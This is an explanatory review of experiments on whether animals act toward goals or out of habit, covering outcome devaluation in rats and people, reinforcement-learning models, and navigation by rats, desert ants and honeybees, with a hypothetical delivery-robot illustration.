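Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice, however. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats' responses were still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Later work found that rats stayed goal-directed for longer if they could choose between two responses during training. Rats also tend to form habits more readily on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule with one pellet per 10 presses, a rat that presses 40 times a minute earns four pellets, while one that presses 20 times earns two. On an interval schedule where a pellet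 becomes available once a minute, both earn one. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, even found that goal-directed control appeared to grow with training.

Dickinson proposes that habits form when an animal experiences little connection between how much it acts and how much reward it gets. A well-trained rat that presses at a steady, high rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it may lose track of what pressing does. This would explain why a second lever helps prevent habits, since the rat spends part of its time not pressing the first.

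### Water that comes anyway

To test the causal criterion, an experimenter leaves the reward as desirable as before but gives it to the animal for nothing. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, did this with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. If he had simply added free water at a fixed rate, the difference that pressing made would have varied with how fast each rat pressed. He therefore set one probability of water for each second in which the rat pressed and another for each second in which it didn't. The difference between them measures how much pressing matters:

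Δ*P* = *P*(water | press) − *P*(water | no press).

Suppose a rat gets water in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, so that Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter raises the probability of water without pressing to 5% as well, Δ*P* falls to zero, and the rat gets about three rewards a minute whatever it does. Psychologists call this procedure contingency degradation. Water still follows pressing as often as before, so a mechanism that strengthened pressing whenever water followed it would keep the rat pressing. Hammond's rats, however, pressed less once pressing no longer changed their chance of getting water.

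The free water might reduce pressing for simpler reasons, for example because the rats spend more time drinking. Dickinson and his co-workers addressed this by announcing the free rewards with a signal such as a sound. The rats got just as many free rewards, but they went on pressing as if pressing produced the reward. People in similar experiments also continued to believe that their own action caused the outcome. Both the rats and the people apparently attributed the free outcomes to the signal and the rest to their own action.

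### Rats that have to taste the food again

A rat can keep working for a food that its body would now reject until it tastes the food again. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments from the early 1990s in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then had an injection that made them ill. In a later test without sugar, only rats that had tasted the sugar again since their illness pressed less. The others pressed as much as rats whose illness had come too late to create an aversion.

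Changes in hunger work the same way. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed in extinction, unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Similarly, a hungrier rat doesn't work harder for a food until it has eaten that food while hungry.

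Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. On their account, illness creates a hidden link between the sugar and feeling sick. When the rat next tastes the sugar, the link makes it taste disgusting, and the rat learns from this that the sugar is no longer worth working for.

Rescorla's results seemed to contradict this. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness following one of the foods, they performed the action for that food less, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on how close the action came to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the others did the reverse. Eight rats had the injection immediately after the session and eight had it six hours later, too late for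 them to connect it with the sugar. In the next day's test, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less.

In a follow-up experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again while the rest had water. Tasting the sugar again made the rats perform the first action less but had no further effect on the second. So the second action, which comes just before the reward, seems to respond directly to the aversion, while the first depends on a value that the rat has to learn by tasting the sugar again.

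Dickinson took these findings to show two levels of motivation. Hunger, thirst and nausea determine how good or bad an outcome is when the animal experiences it. The animal also represents goals, such as getting sugar, and learns their values from those experiences. A goal's learned value can be out of date for a while, so a rat will work for something that would disgust it. An account of wanting based on bodily needs alone would miss this difference between what a rat needs and what it is pursuing. So a rat that keeps pressing after devaluation hasn't necessarily formed a habit, because the value that guides its pressing may not have changed yet.

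### Stored values and looking ahead

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan turned the distinction between goals and habits into a computational theory. *The Goal Circuit Model*, by Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, describes the theory's two systems, both of which learn from reward. The "model-free" system stores a value for each action without storing what the action leads to. The "model-based" system learns how the environment works and searches through the likely consequences of each action. The theory places the first system in part of the striatum, deep in the brain, and the second in the prefrontal cortex.

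Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever is worth 10. The model-free system stores only that value. The model-based system stores that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are worth 10, and calculates the value of pressing from these when needed. If the rat gets ill and then finds the pellets disgusting, their value falls to 0. The model-based system now calculates that pressing is worth 0, but the model-free system still stores 10 because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since.

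The theory also explains why the test must withhold the pellets and include a control group. Suppose each press moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward what that press yielded. After ten presses that yield nothing, the value falls from 10 to about 3.5 in a model-free rat, whether or not it dislikes the pellets. If the experimenters delivered pellets, the value would fall to about 3.5 only in a rat that disliked them and would stay at 10 in one that did not. The two rats would then behave differently, and the experimenters could wrongly conclude that the rat that disliked the pellets was looking ahead.

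Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain chooses between looking ahead and using stored values, depending on which it expects to be more accurate. Early in training, stored values are unreliable because they rest on few experiences, so the brain looks ahead. With practice, the stored values become more reliable and can take over. Cooper and colleagues object that people can override a well-practised sequence at any point, and can control an action as a whole or step by step. They think this fits better with a deliberate system that occasionally nudges a routine one, like a rider on a horse that knows the way home. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) instead tries to explain habit formation with one learning model, and simulates devaluation tests after 1 to 40 training sessions.

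Passing a devaluation test doesn't require a step-by-step search either. In 1993, Dayan described a scheme, now called the successor representation, that stores which future states usually follow an action and keeps their values separately. The value of pressing is then

*V*(press) = Σ *M*(press, *s*) × *R*(*s*),

where *M*(press, *s*) is how much the rat expects to be in state *s* after pressing, and *R*(*s*) is what that state is worth. If *M*(press, pellets) is 1 and the pellets' value drops from 10 to 0, the value of pressing drops to 0 immediately.

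The experimenter must change the path rather than the reward to tell this scheme from a search. Suppose pressing the lever opens a door to a corridor that leads to pellets. The experimenter puts the rat in the corridor without letting it press the lever. The corridor now leads to an empty dish. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever. The table shows the value of pressing under each scheme before the rat presses again.

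| What the rat stores | After ordinary training | Pellets now disgusting | Corridor now leads to an empty dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for pressing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A prediction that pressing leads to pellets | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each step from lever to pellets | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Ida Momennejad and her co-authors (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths, which suggests that people relied partly on stored predictions. Passing the standard devaluation test is still evidence that an animal anticipates the outcome and takes the outcome's current value into account, which is most of what the value criterion requires.

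Contingency degradation is weaker evidence of looking ahead, because the animal usually experiences the new arrangement during the test. A model-free rat could store a value for not pressing as well as one for pressing. Once free water arrives as often as earned water, the value of not pressing rises to match that of pressing. The rat would then press less because pressing takes effort, even if it knew nothing about what pressing causes.

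### Five attempts to give people habits

People seem to have habits. In one field experiment, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Creating a habit in the laboratory by repetition is much harder.

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her co-authors trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. Participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues later reported five experiments in which longer training had no such effect (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018).

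| Participants | What they worked for | Amount of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Pictures of coins worth points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 key presses |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 key presses |

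In the shock experiment, people learned to press one of two pedals to cancel a coming shock. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. Extra training made no reliable difference. When noise replaced the shocks, the group given 48 training trials differed somewhat from the group given 4, but the group given 96 did not.

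The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely. In the second, de Wit and colleagues added a test in which each signal appeared for only 0.8 seconds, to leave little time for thought. Both groups still did well. On average, people pressed on about 22 of 27 trials for the snack they wanted and on fewer than 3 of 27 for the other.

Repetition may still produce habits in people, despite these failures. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, and note that some people continued to respond for the devalued outcomes. But a person who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test can't distinguish the two. They therefore suggest that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do poorly on such tests, may have trouble with goal-directed control rather than unusually strong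 habits.

Their review also describes a problem for the computational theory. Researchers can use a separate decision task to estimate how much a person relies on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, as the theory predicts. But reliance on model-free learning, which should correspond to habit according to the theory, was unrelated to how well people adjusted.

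### Did the snack lose its value?

Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, one by Eva Pool and her colleagues and the other by Rani Gera and his colleagues, also found no effect of longer training. But in both, most people kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day's training. The researchers concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that more training adds little.

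Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later, or they might have stopped eating before they were full to get the experiment over with. The researchers' own experiment used money instead of food and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most students stopped responding for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who continued, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier datasets found a similar pattern.

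This seems the better explanation, although the reanalysis wasn't part of the original plan and correlations can't prove it. If people form habits within a day, three days of practice should still strengthen them. As with the rats that haven't tasted the sugar again, the experimenter may have changed the outcome without changing its value to the participant.

Tests of the causal criterion in people haven't revealed habits either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, 50 students pressed keys for coins in two-minute blocks over three days. They trained on one signal for 24 blocks and on another for 6. During training, pressing brought coins in 60% of seconds and not pressing brought none. In the test blocks, pressing still brought coins in 60% of seconds, but not pressing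 brought them in 90%, so a student could expect 108 rewards per block by never pressing, compared with 72 by pressing every second. Pressing fell from 90% of seconds to 38% for the signal with longer training, and from 88% to 36% for the signal with shorter training. The other two experiments also found no effect of longer training.

Molinero and colleagues adapted their task from *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, in which people pressed a space bar for 25p rewards and rated after each block how much pressing caused the rewards. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder judged the connection as accurately as healthy people, but pressed more than healthy people when it was weak. So a person can know that an action has little effect and still perform it, which is why the causal criterion requires the action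 to depend on that knowledge.

Time pressure has given better results, at least in some tasks. People who practise a response to a signal and then learn a new one tend to make the old response when they have to answer very quickly, but answer correctly when they have more time. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared this kind of task with a devaluation task and got different results from the two. The comparison is limited because different people did each task and the study didn't vary the amount of training. A fast error shows that the old response is ready first, and that response may be a habit in this sense even if the person would reject it a moment later.

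### Thirsty crickets

Insects can pass part of the devaluation test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes crickets that had gone three days without water and learned to associate an odour with water in four trials. The next day, after drinking their fill, they no longer preferred that odour. After more extensive training, however, crickets still preferred the odour even when they had drunk their fill. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports that drinking leaves the odour preferences of untrained crickets unchanged, so it doesn't simply stop crickets from responding to smells.

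When experimenters pair the sugar that honeybees have learned to expect with bitter quinine, the bees behave like the rats in the early experiments. Both seem to anticipate a particular outcome and respond according to its current value.

But the training in these studies is Pavlovian, meaning the odour signals water whatever the cricket does. The cricket never has to learn that its own action produces water, so its behaviour is relevant to the value criterion but doesn't test the causal one. To test the causal criterion, an experimenter would have to teach the cricket to do something for water and then supply the water whether or not the cricket does it.

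### Must an animal represent causes?

Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes argued in 1990 that an animal's action comes from beliefs and desires only if the action meets Dickinson's criteria. Carruthers accepts that Dickinson's rats reason about means and ends, but denies that a creature must represent causes to have beliefs. He thinks that honeybees combine beliefs with desires.

Carruthers gives the example of a bird that returns to seeds it has hidden. The bird wants food, remembers where the seeds are and flies there. It doesn't need to think that flying in a certain direction will cause it to be in a certain place. Similarly, someone who wants a beer and remembers that there is one in the fridge walks to the kitchen without thinking of walking as a cause of getting beer. Dickinson assumed that behaviour without causal reasoning must be innate or the product of conditioning. Carruthers replies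 that animals also learn where things are, and that this knowledge can guide actions that are neither innate nor conditioned.

He also describes rats that found food in both a small dark room and a large white room of a maze. The next day, away from the maze, they got food in another large white room and a shock in another small dark one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room. The experimenters had changed the value of dark rooms to the rats, and the rats changed their route without having been shocked in the maze. Their choice therefore depended on the current value of a place, whether or not they represented walking as a cause.

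An experiment by Wayne Hershberger (1986) shows that the causal criterion does guard against a real mistake. He put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. A chick that walked one metre toward the bowl ended up a metre farther from it, so it had to walk away to get nearer. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson took this as a reason to doubt that even an ordinary chick walks to its food because it knows that walking will get it there. Food, or a signal of food, may simply make the chick approach.

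Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied in 1995 that this requirement is too strict. Approaching an object brings it nearer almost everywhere outside Hershberger's runway, so an animal might hold that belief too firmly to revise it in a laboratory where it is false. A person in such a runway might also take some time to learn to walk away from what she wanted. The chicks' failure to adjust to the reversed runway doesn't show what guides them under normal conditions.

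Allen and Bekoff are right that failing the test doesn't prove that an animal has no goals. But their reply doesn't explain the chick's ordinary approach to food, since a simple tendency to approach food would look the same. Carruthers's bird suggests a better compromise, which is to test whether an action depends on information about how it leads to the outcome, without requiring that this information be about causes. If birds stop flying to a hiding place they have emptied but still visit full ones, their flights depend on what they know about where each flight leads. Seed-hiding birds generally don't return to places they have emptied. Distinguishing such knowledge from a learned response to landmarks takes further experiments on navigation.

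### Devaluing the depot

To run these tests on the delivery robots, the company would have to change the depot's value. The map robot that weighs destinations against each other gets 10 points for reaching the depot and 6 for the harbour, and loses a point per kilometre. If the depot's value falls to 0, the 5 km drive there nets −5 points and the 2 km drive to the harbour still nets 4, so the robot immediately switches to the harbour. The line follower and the turn-list robot still go to the depot, because nothing in them registers its value.

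To test the causal criterion, the company could tow any robot that stays in the garage to the depot for free.

| Change | Line follower | Turn-list robot | Map robot with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot loses its value | Drives to the depot | Drives to the depot | Drives to the harbour |
| Robots that stay put get a free tow to the depot | Drives to the depot | Drives to the depot | Drives to the depot, unless it also considers waiting |

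The map robot nets 5 points by driving to the depot and would net 10 by waiting for the tow. But if its program compares only routes, it never evaluates waiting, so the robot fails this test even though it plans. It still responds to other changes in the results of its actions, such as a closed road. A robot can therefore use knowledge of what its actions do without comparing them with doing nothing.

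The version of the turn-list robot that learns its turns from reward resembles the overtrained rat. If the company stops valuing deliveries to the red gate, the robot keeps turning right at the church because its stored value estimate for that turn is still high. The estimate falls only after further trips go unrewarded.

An engineer could also make the line follower pass the devaluation test by adding a rule that keeps it in the garage whenever someone marks the depot as worthless. The test is persuasive for rats because no one wrote such a rule for them. They had never found those pellets disgusting before the injection, so they couldn't have learned from experience to stop pressing for pellets that disgusted them.

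## Navigation experiments: following a route or heading for a place

A bird that returns to hidden seeds may know where they are, or it may have learned to turn left at a certain tree. To tell the two apart, experimenters start the animal from a new place, block its path, move its landmarks, or carry it somewhere else and let it go.

### Caterpillars, wasps and spiders

Some caterpillars climb trees in spring and eat the young leaves at the top. The physiologist Jacques Loeb argued more than a century ago that they simply move toward light. On the usual account, when more light enters one eye, the legs on that side slow down, which turns the caterpillar toward the brighter side. A caterpillar blinded in one eye walks in circles. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve. Normally the light leads them to leaves, much as the painted line leads the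 line follower to the depot.

The *Sphex* wasp is the best-known case of apparently mindless repetition. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in alone as if to check for intruders before coming out to fetch it. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way off while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in again, and she repeated this about 40 times as Fabre kept moving the cricket. Fred Keijzer pointed out in *The Sphex Story* (2013) that philosophers who retell this story usually leave out what happened when Fabre tried the same trick on another colony. Those wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, so the behaviour is less rigid than the usual story suggests. The repetition is also weak evidence about where the wasp is trying to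 take the cricket, since a second check makes some sense if something has just disturbed the entrance.

*Portia* spiders, whose long detours follow a visual rule, are harder to classify. Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew (1999) watched spiders choose between raised paths, only one of which led to prey without a gap. By their account, the spider looks along horizontal lines leading away from the prey, and looks back toward the prey when a line ends. It therefore spends more time looking at the unbroken path, then heads for it. This takes much less work than comparing whole routes. But in an earlier experiment by Tarsitano and Robert Jackson, spiders that had lost sight of the prey often walked past the start of a useless path to reach one that led to it. They must have kept some information about which way to go, even if a simple rule had supplied it.

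### Turning right or going west

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze. Clark Hull thought that situations come to trigger movements, while Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how their surroundings are laid out. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes the maze that Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish built in 1946 to decide between the two views. The maze had four arms in a cross, and rats started from the north or south arm and looked for food in the east or west arm.

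In the place task, the food was always in the same arm. If that was the west arm, a rat had to turn right when it started from the north and left from the south. In the response task, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the place task much faster, and Tolman and his co-authors concluded that heading for a place comes more naturally to a rat than learning a turn. Later experiments often found the opposite. According to Goodman, either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the rat can see around the maze and how aroused it is.

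Another version of the maze shows which kind of learning guides a particular rat's behavior. The rat always starts from the south and finds food in the west, so "turn left" and "go west" both work. The experimenter then starts it from the north. If the rat turns left again, it ends up in the east arm, but if it goes to where the food was, it turns right.

Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) trained rats on the same task, with four trials a day, and gave them this test on days 8 and 16. Shortly before each test, they injected either saline, which has no effect, or lidocaine, which temporarily silences brain tissue. The injections went into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum. The table shows what most of the rats in each condition did.

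| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

With practice, the untreated rats changed from going to a place to repeating a turn. The most informative result, in the bottom right of the table, is that rats went back to the place when the caudate nucleus was silenced on day 16, so they hadn't forgotten where the food was. Someone who tested only untreated rats on day 16 could easily have concluded that the rats knew nothing about the place.

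A rat that repeats a left turn may do so out of habit or because it expects the turn to bring food. To distinguish these, Yutaka Kosaki, John Pearce and Anthony McGregor (2018) combined the test with outcome devaluation. When rats had eaten their fill of the food beforehand, more of them repeated the turn and fewer went to the place. This suggests that going to the place depended on wanting the food and that repeating the turn did not, at least in this maze.

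A rat that runs to the west arm of a maze may be heading for that location or just heading west. An experimenter can test which by sliding the whole maze sideways, so that a rat heading west ends up somewhere new. Darlene Skinner and her co-authors (2003) found that rats easily learned a turn or a direction but had trouble learning to go to a fixed location when the maze moved between two overlapping positions. Some of the rats in the older experiments may therefore have been heading west rather than heading for a place.

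### The shortcut that few rats take

Tolman also wanted to define a rat's expectation by what the rat does. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) proposed, roughly, that a hungry rat that has learned one path to food expects food at location L if, when that path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one that points straight at L.

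Experimenters trained 56 female rats to follow a winding path to food, then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones arranged in a fan. Of the 53 rats whose choices counted, 19 (36%) took the path that led almost exactly to where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 paths in the analysis, about 8% would have taken it. Psychology textbooks have since treated this result as evidence that rats have a "cognitive map", an internal representation of places and how they relate to one another.

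*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, January 2026) is the first reanalysis of all the attempts to repeat the experiment. It covers 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the one they had learned, and in 26% they had no preference. Even some of the successes are doubtful, since one involved four blind rats and the people in two others turned out to be following a visual cue.

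The original experiment also had problems. The only lamp in the room stood behind the food, so a rat could have run toward the light. The six leftmost paths, which all led away from the food, were shorter than the others because the room was too small. When a rat chose one of these, the experimenters ignored that choice and counted its next one instead. Duvelle and Grieves don't think any of these problems fully explains why the result is so hard to repeat. Still, the experiment is no longer strong evidence of a map, and the plus-maze is better evidence that rats can learn more than a series of turns.

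### How an ant keeps track of its nest

A desert ant can take a shortcut home after a single trip. It wanders about in search of food, sometimes more than 100 metres from its nest, and then runs back in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of its direction and distance from the nest by summing its own movements. After each stretch of length *s* in compass direction *θ*, the ant in effect updates two totals,

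*x* → *x* + *s* cos *θ* and *y* → *y* + *s* sin *θ*,

and home is then at (−*x*, −*y*) from where it stands. An ant that walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north has its nest 30 metres to the west and 40 to the south, which is 50 metres away in a straight line. This pair of numbers is its home vector.

Moving the ant shows that it uses this sum. If someone catches the ant at the food and releases it 20 metres farther east, on unfamiliar ground where it can't see that it has been moved, it runs in the direction that would have taken it home. If it runs the whole 50 metres, it stops about 20 metres east of the nest and begins to search in widening loops. Some species stop sooner. In Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng (2017), *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment*, Australian desert ants with two days' experience of a route ran less of the homeward distance on unfamiliar ground than ants on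 their first trip.

Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) changed the ants' estimate of distance instead. They let ants walk 10 metres along a channel to food, then glued stilts of pig bristle to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts searched for the nest at about 15 metres, and those with shortened legs at about 6. Both groups had apparently taken roughly the right number of steps. When they later walked both out and back on their altered legs, they stopped at about the right distance.

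An ant can follow its sum even when this leads it away from the nest. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a salt-pan ant carried from the food directly to its nest entrance hurries away in the direction that would have led from the food to the nest. It does this even though the nest smells right and nestmates are running in and out. It resets its sum only inside the nest. This behaviour makes more sense if the ant is bringing its sum to zero than if its goal is to get to the nest.

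### From one feeder to another

Voegeli and colleagues also showed that path integration can produce the kind of shortcut that people had taken as evidence of a map. They trained ants in Tunisia to visit two feeders, A and B, which were 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest in directions 45° apart. The ants ran in metal channels that let them see a strip of sky but no landmarks. The experimenters then removed the food and opened a new channel that led from A both toward B and in the opposite direction.

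Of 60 trained ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side of the starting point. If the ants had chosen sides at random, a split at least this uneven would occur a little more than 1% of the time. Of 17 ants that knew only A, 8 turned first on one side and 9 on the other. The trained ants gradually extended their search toward B, which was 4.1 metres away. When an ant sees only a strip of sky, its compass has an error that varies predictably with the time of day. The peaks of the search shifted with this error, which is good evidence that the ants were relying on the sky and their own movements.

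The ant could calculate this shortcut in two ways. Suppose A is 4.5 metres north of the nest and B is about 4 metres north and 4 metres east. The ant could subtract its stored vector for A from its stored vector for B, or it could subtract the sum of its current trip from the stored vector for B. Both give the same course, about 4 metres east and half a metre south, because an ant that has walked to A has a current sum equal to A's vector. Voegeli and colleagues favour the second method, since the ant already uses it on an ordinary trip to B. With this method, the ant would not need to know how A and B are related.

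An experimenter could separate the two by giving each feeder recognisable surroundings and carrying an ant from the nest to A. The ant's sum would still be zero. If it could only compare B's vector with its sum, it would walk 4 metres north and 4 metres east from A and end up 4.5 metres north of B. An ant that recognised A and knew where it was could go straight to B. Nobody has done this under well-controlled conditions, though Voegeli and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which the ants failed.

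### Turning until the view looks familiar

Ants that live among grass and bushes also learn their routes by sight. Martin Kohler and Wehner (2005) studied Australian desert ants, each of which had its own winding path home through the tussocks. They caught ants that had almost reached the nest, and so had home vectors near zero, and put them back on the route. The ants followed their usual paths home whether they were released at the start of the route or in the middle, so they weren't replaying a fixed series of movements.

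| Where the experimenter moves the ant | Path integration predicts | Route memory predicts | What ants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the food to unfamiliar ground | It runs its home vector, then searches | It finds no good match | Run some or all of the vector, then search |
| From near the nest back onto its route | It searches where it is | It follows the route home | Follow the route home |
| From the food to the nest entrance | It runs past the nest | It recognises the nest | Salt-pan ants run past the nest |

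It would be natural to suppose that the second kind of ant recognises places along the way and knows how each leads to the next. Baddeley, Graham and colleagues (2012), in *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity*, showed that it could manage with much less. Their simulated ant first travels home by path integration, avoiding obstacles, and stores the panoramic views it sees on the way. It can later repeat the route as follows:

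1. Turn on the spot and take in the view in each direction.
2. Compare each of these views with every stored view, by adding up the squared differences in brightness between corresponding pixels.
3. Find the direction in which the smallest difference occurs.
4. Move 10 cm in that direction and start again.

This works because an ant mostly faces the way it walks. The views it stores are therefore ones it saw while heading along the route, and each matches well only when the ant faces that way again. Suppose an ant stored a view in which the skyline was 9 units high ahead, 2 to the right, 1 behind and 4 to the left. It now stands a little to one side of the route, where the heights in the same compass directions are 8, 2, 1 and 5.

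| Direction the ant faces | Heights ahead, right, behind, left | Squared difference from the stored view |
|---|---|---|
| Along the route | 8, 2, 1, 5 | 2 |
| Turned 90° right | 2, 1, 5, 8 | 82 |
| Turned around | 1, 5, 8, 2 | 126 |
| Turned 90° left | 5, 8, 2, 1 | 62 |

The ant moves along the route because the view in that direction differs least from the views it has learned, although it has never stood in exactly this spot. It doesn't have to work out which part of the route it is on. Baddeley and colleagues say that the ant uses a view to answer "what should I do?" rather than "where am I?".

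In the first test, the simulated ant got home on eight of nine runs over three routes, despite random errors in its heading. On the ninth, a large tussock filled its view and drew it off course. A second version replaced the stored views with a small neural network, which was trained on each view once and did not store it. The network could only rate how familiar a new view was, but the ant got home on all nine runs. In more cluttered surroundings, two of four attempts succeeded after one training run and all four did after eight. *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory* (2016) ran the same procedure on a model of the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning, over 15 routes of about 8 metres each.

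The ant's behavior at the nest shows that no place serves as the destination in this model. When Baddeley and colleagues let the simulation continue, the ant walked past the nest and kept going in the same direction. It had no stored view that faced back toward the nest and no other way to detect that it had arrived.

Real ants make short looping walks around the nest before they start foraging. When the researchers added views from such a walk, the simulated ant circled the nest, as if looking for the entrance, instead of running on. The only change was a larger collection of views, though someone watching would naturally say that the ant now had the nest as its goal. Its end state had moved from somewhere far away to the area around the nest, but it still had no internal state that stood for the nest.

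Baddeley and colleagues admit that the model is unrealistic in making the ant stop to scan at every step, because real ants on a familiar route usually keep walking purposefully. The nest's location also still plays a part, since the first trip home relied on path integration. The route memory works like a list of turns that the ant recorded while path integration was guiding it home.

### Do bees have a map?

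Honeybees seem more likely to have a mental map, because they fly over large areas and can get home from places where nobody trained them. James Gould reported in 1986 that bees carried to a new site flew directly to a familiar feeder if there was a prominent landmark near the release point. Other researchers couldn't reproduce this result.

Randolf Menzel and his co-workers then tracked bees with radar. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes their 2005 experiment, in which bees learned to fly to a feeder, say to the east of the hive. The researchers caught the bees as they left the feeder and released them somewhere to the north of it. The bees first flew west, as path integration would predict, and then searched in loops. Eventually most flew straight to the hive, while others flew to the feeder first and then home. Menzel's group concluded that the bees had located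 themselves on a mental map and worked out a course.

Cruse and Wehner simulated an insect that had no map to see how much of this it could do. It had path integration and separate memories that each linked a landmark to a direction of travel. Other units determined whether the insect was outbound or inbound and which of two food sources it was seeking. A landmark learned on the way home had no effect on an outbound insect, and the insect couldn't combine two stored vectors. Even so, it flew from one empty feeder to another by a path it had never taken. After a displacement like that of Menzel's bees, it flew the full length of its vector, searched until it found a familiar landmark, and followed the direction stored with it.

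The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner suggest that the bees' outbound and inbound states were both active and alternately controlled the flight. They admit that this doesn't explain why the outbound state was active at all. A map explains more directly how the bees could choose between two destinations, but it doesn't explain why a bee that had just fed would go back to the feeder either.

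Their simulation shows that separate memories could produce most of the behaviour, but not that bees use them. They argue that the simpler hypothesis should be preferred if it works. That is reasonable as long as it doesn't need new assumptions for each experiment, and it has some difficulty explaining two later ones.

In 2014, James Cheeseman, Menzel and their co-authors anaesthetised bees for six hours, which delayed the bees' internal clocks, so they misjudged compass directions from the sun. When released elsewhere, the bees first flew in the wrong direction, as expected, but then got home about as well as normal bees. The researchers took this as proof of a map, because directions stored relative to the sun should have stayed wrong. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees could have matched the shape of the skyline, much as Baddeley's simulated ant matches its views. This reply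 seems right, since the clock treatment doesn't change how the landscape looks.

The second experiment is harder to explain. The angle and duration of a honeybee's waggle dance tell other bees the direction and distance of food. Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and their co-authors (2023) caught bees that had followed a dance, carried them to distant sites and tracked them by radar. A bee that treated the dance only as a flying instruction should have flown that direction and distance from the release site and searched there. The bees did start by flying the indicated direction and distance, but their searches then shifted toward the true location of the food. They had never been there, so they could not have stored a direction to it from any landmark.

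To head for the food, such a bee would have to work out where it is and combine this with what it learned from the dance. Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect can't do this. A sceptic can say that the searches were only biased toward the food, and that familiar landmarks may have drawn the bees back into an area that happened to be nearer to it. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that bees fit a location they learn from a dance into a wider knowledge of the landscape. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, describes that knowledge as a network of remembered views tied to compass directions and places.

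*Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) gives a useful standard for a map. An animal with a map should be able to recover its coordinates from what it sees and predict what it will see from its coordinates. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found part of the first ability in walking bumblebees, which kept several vectors in long-term memory and could recall them at a familiar location to get home. Patel and colleagues regard this as a foundation for a map rather than proof of one.

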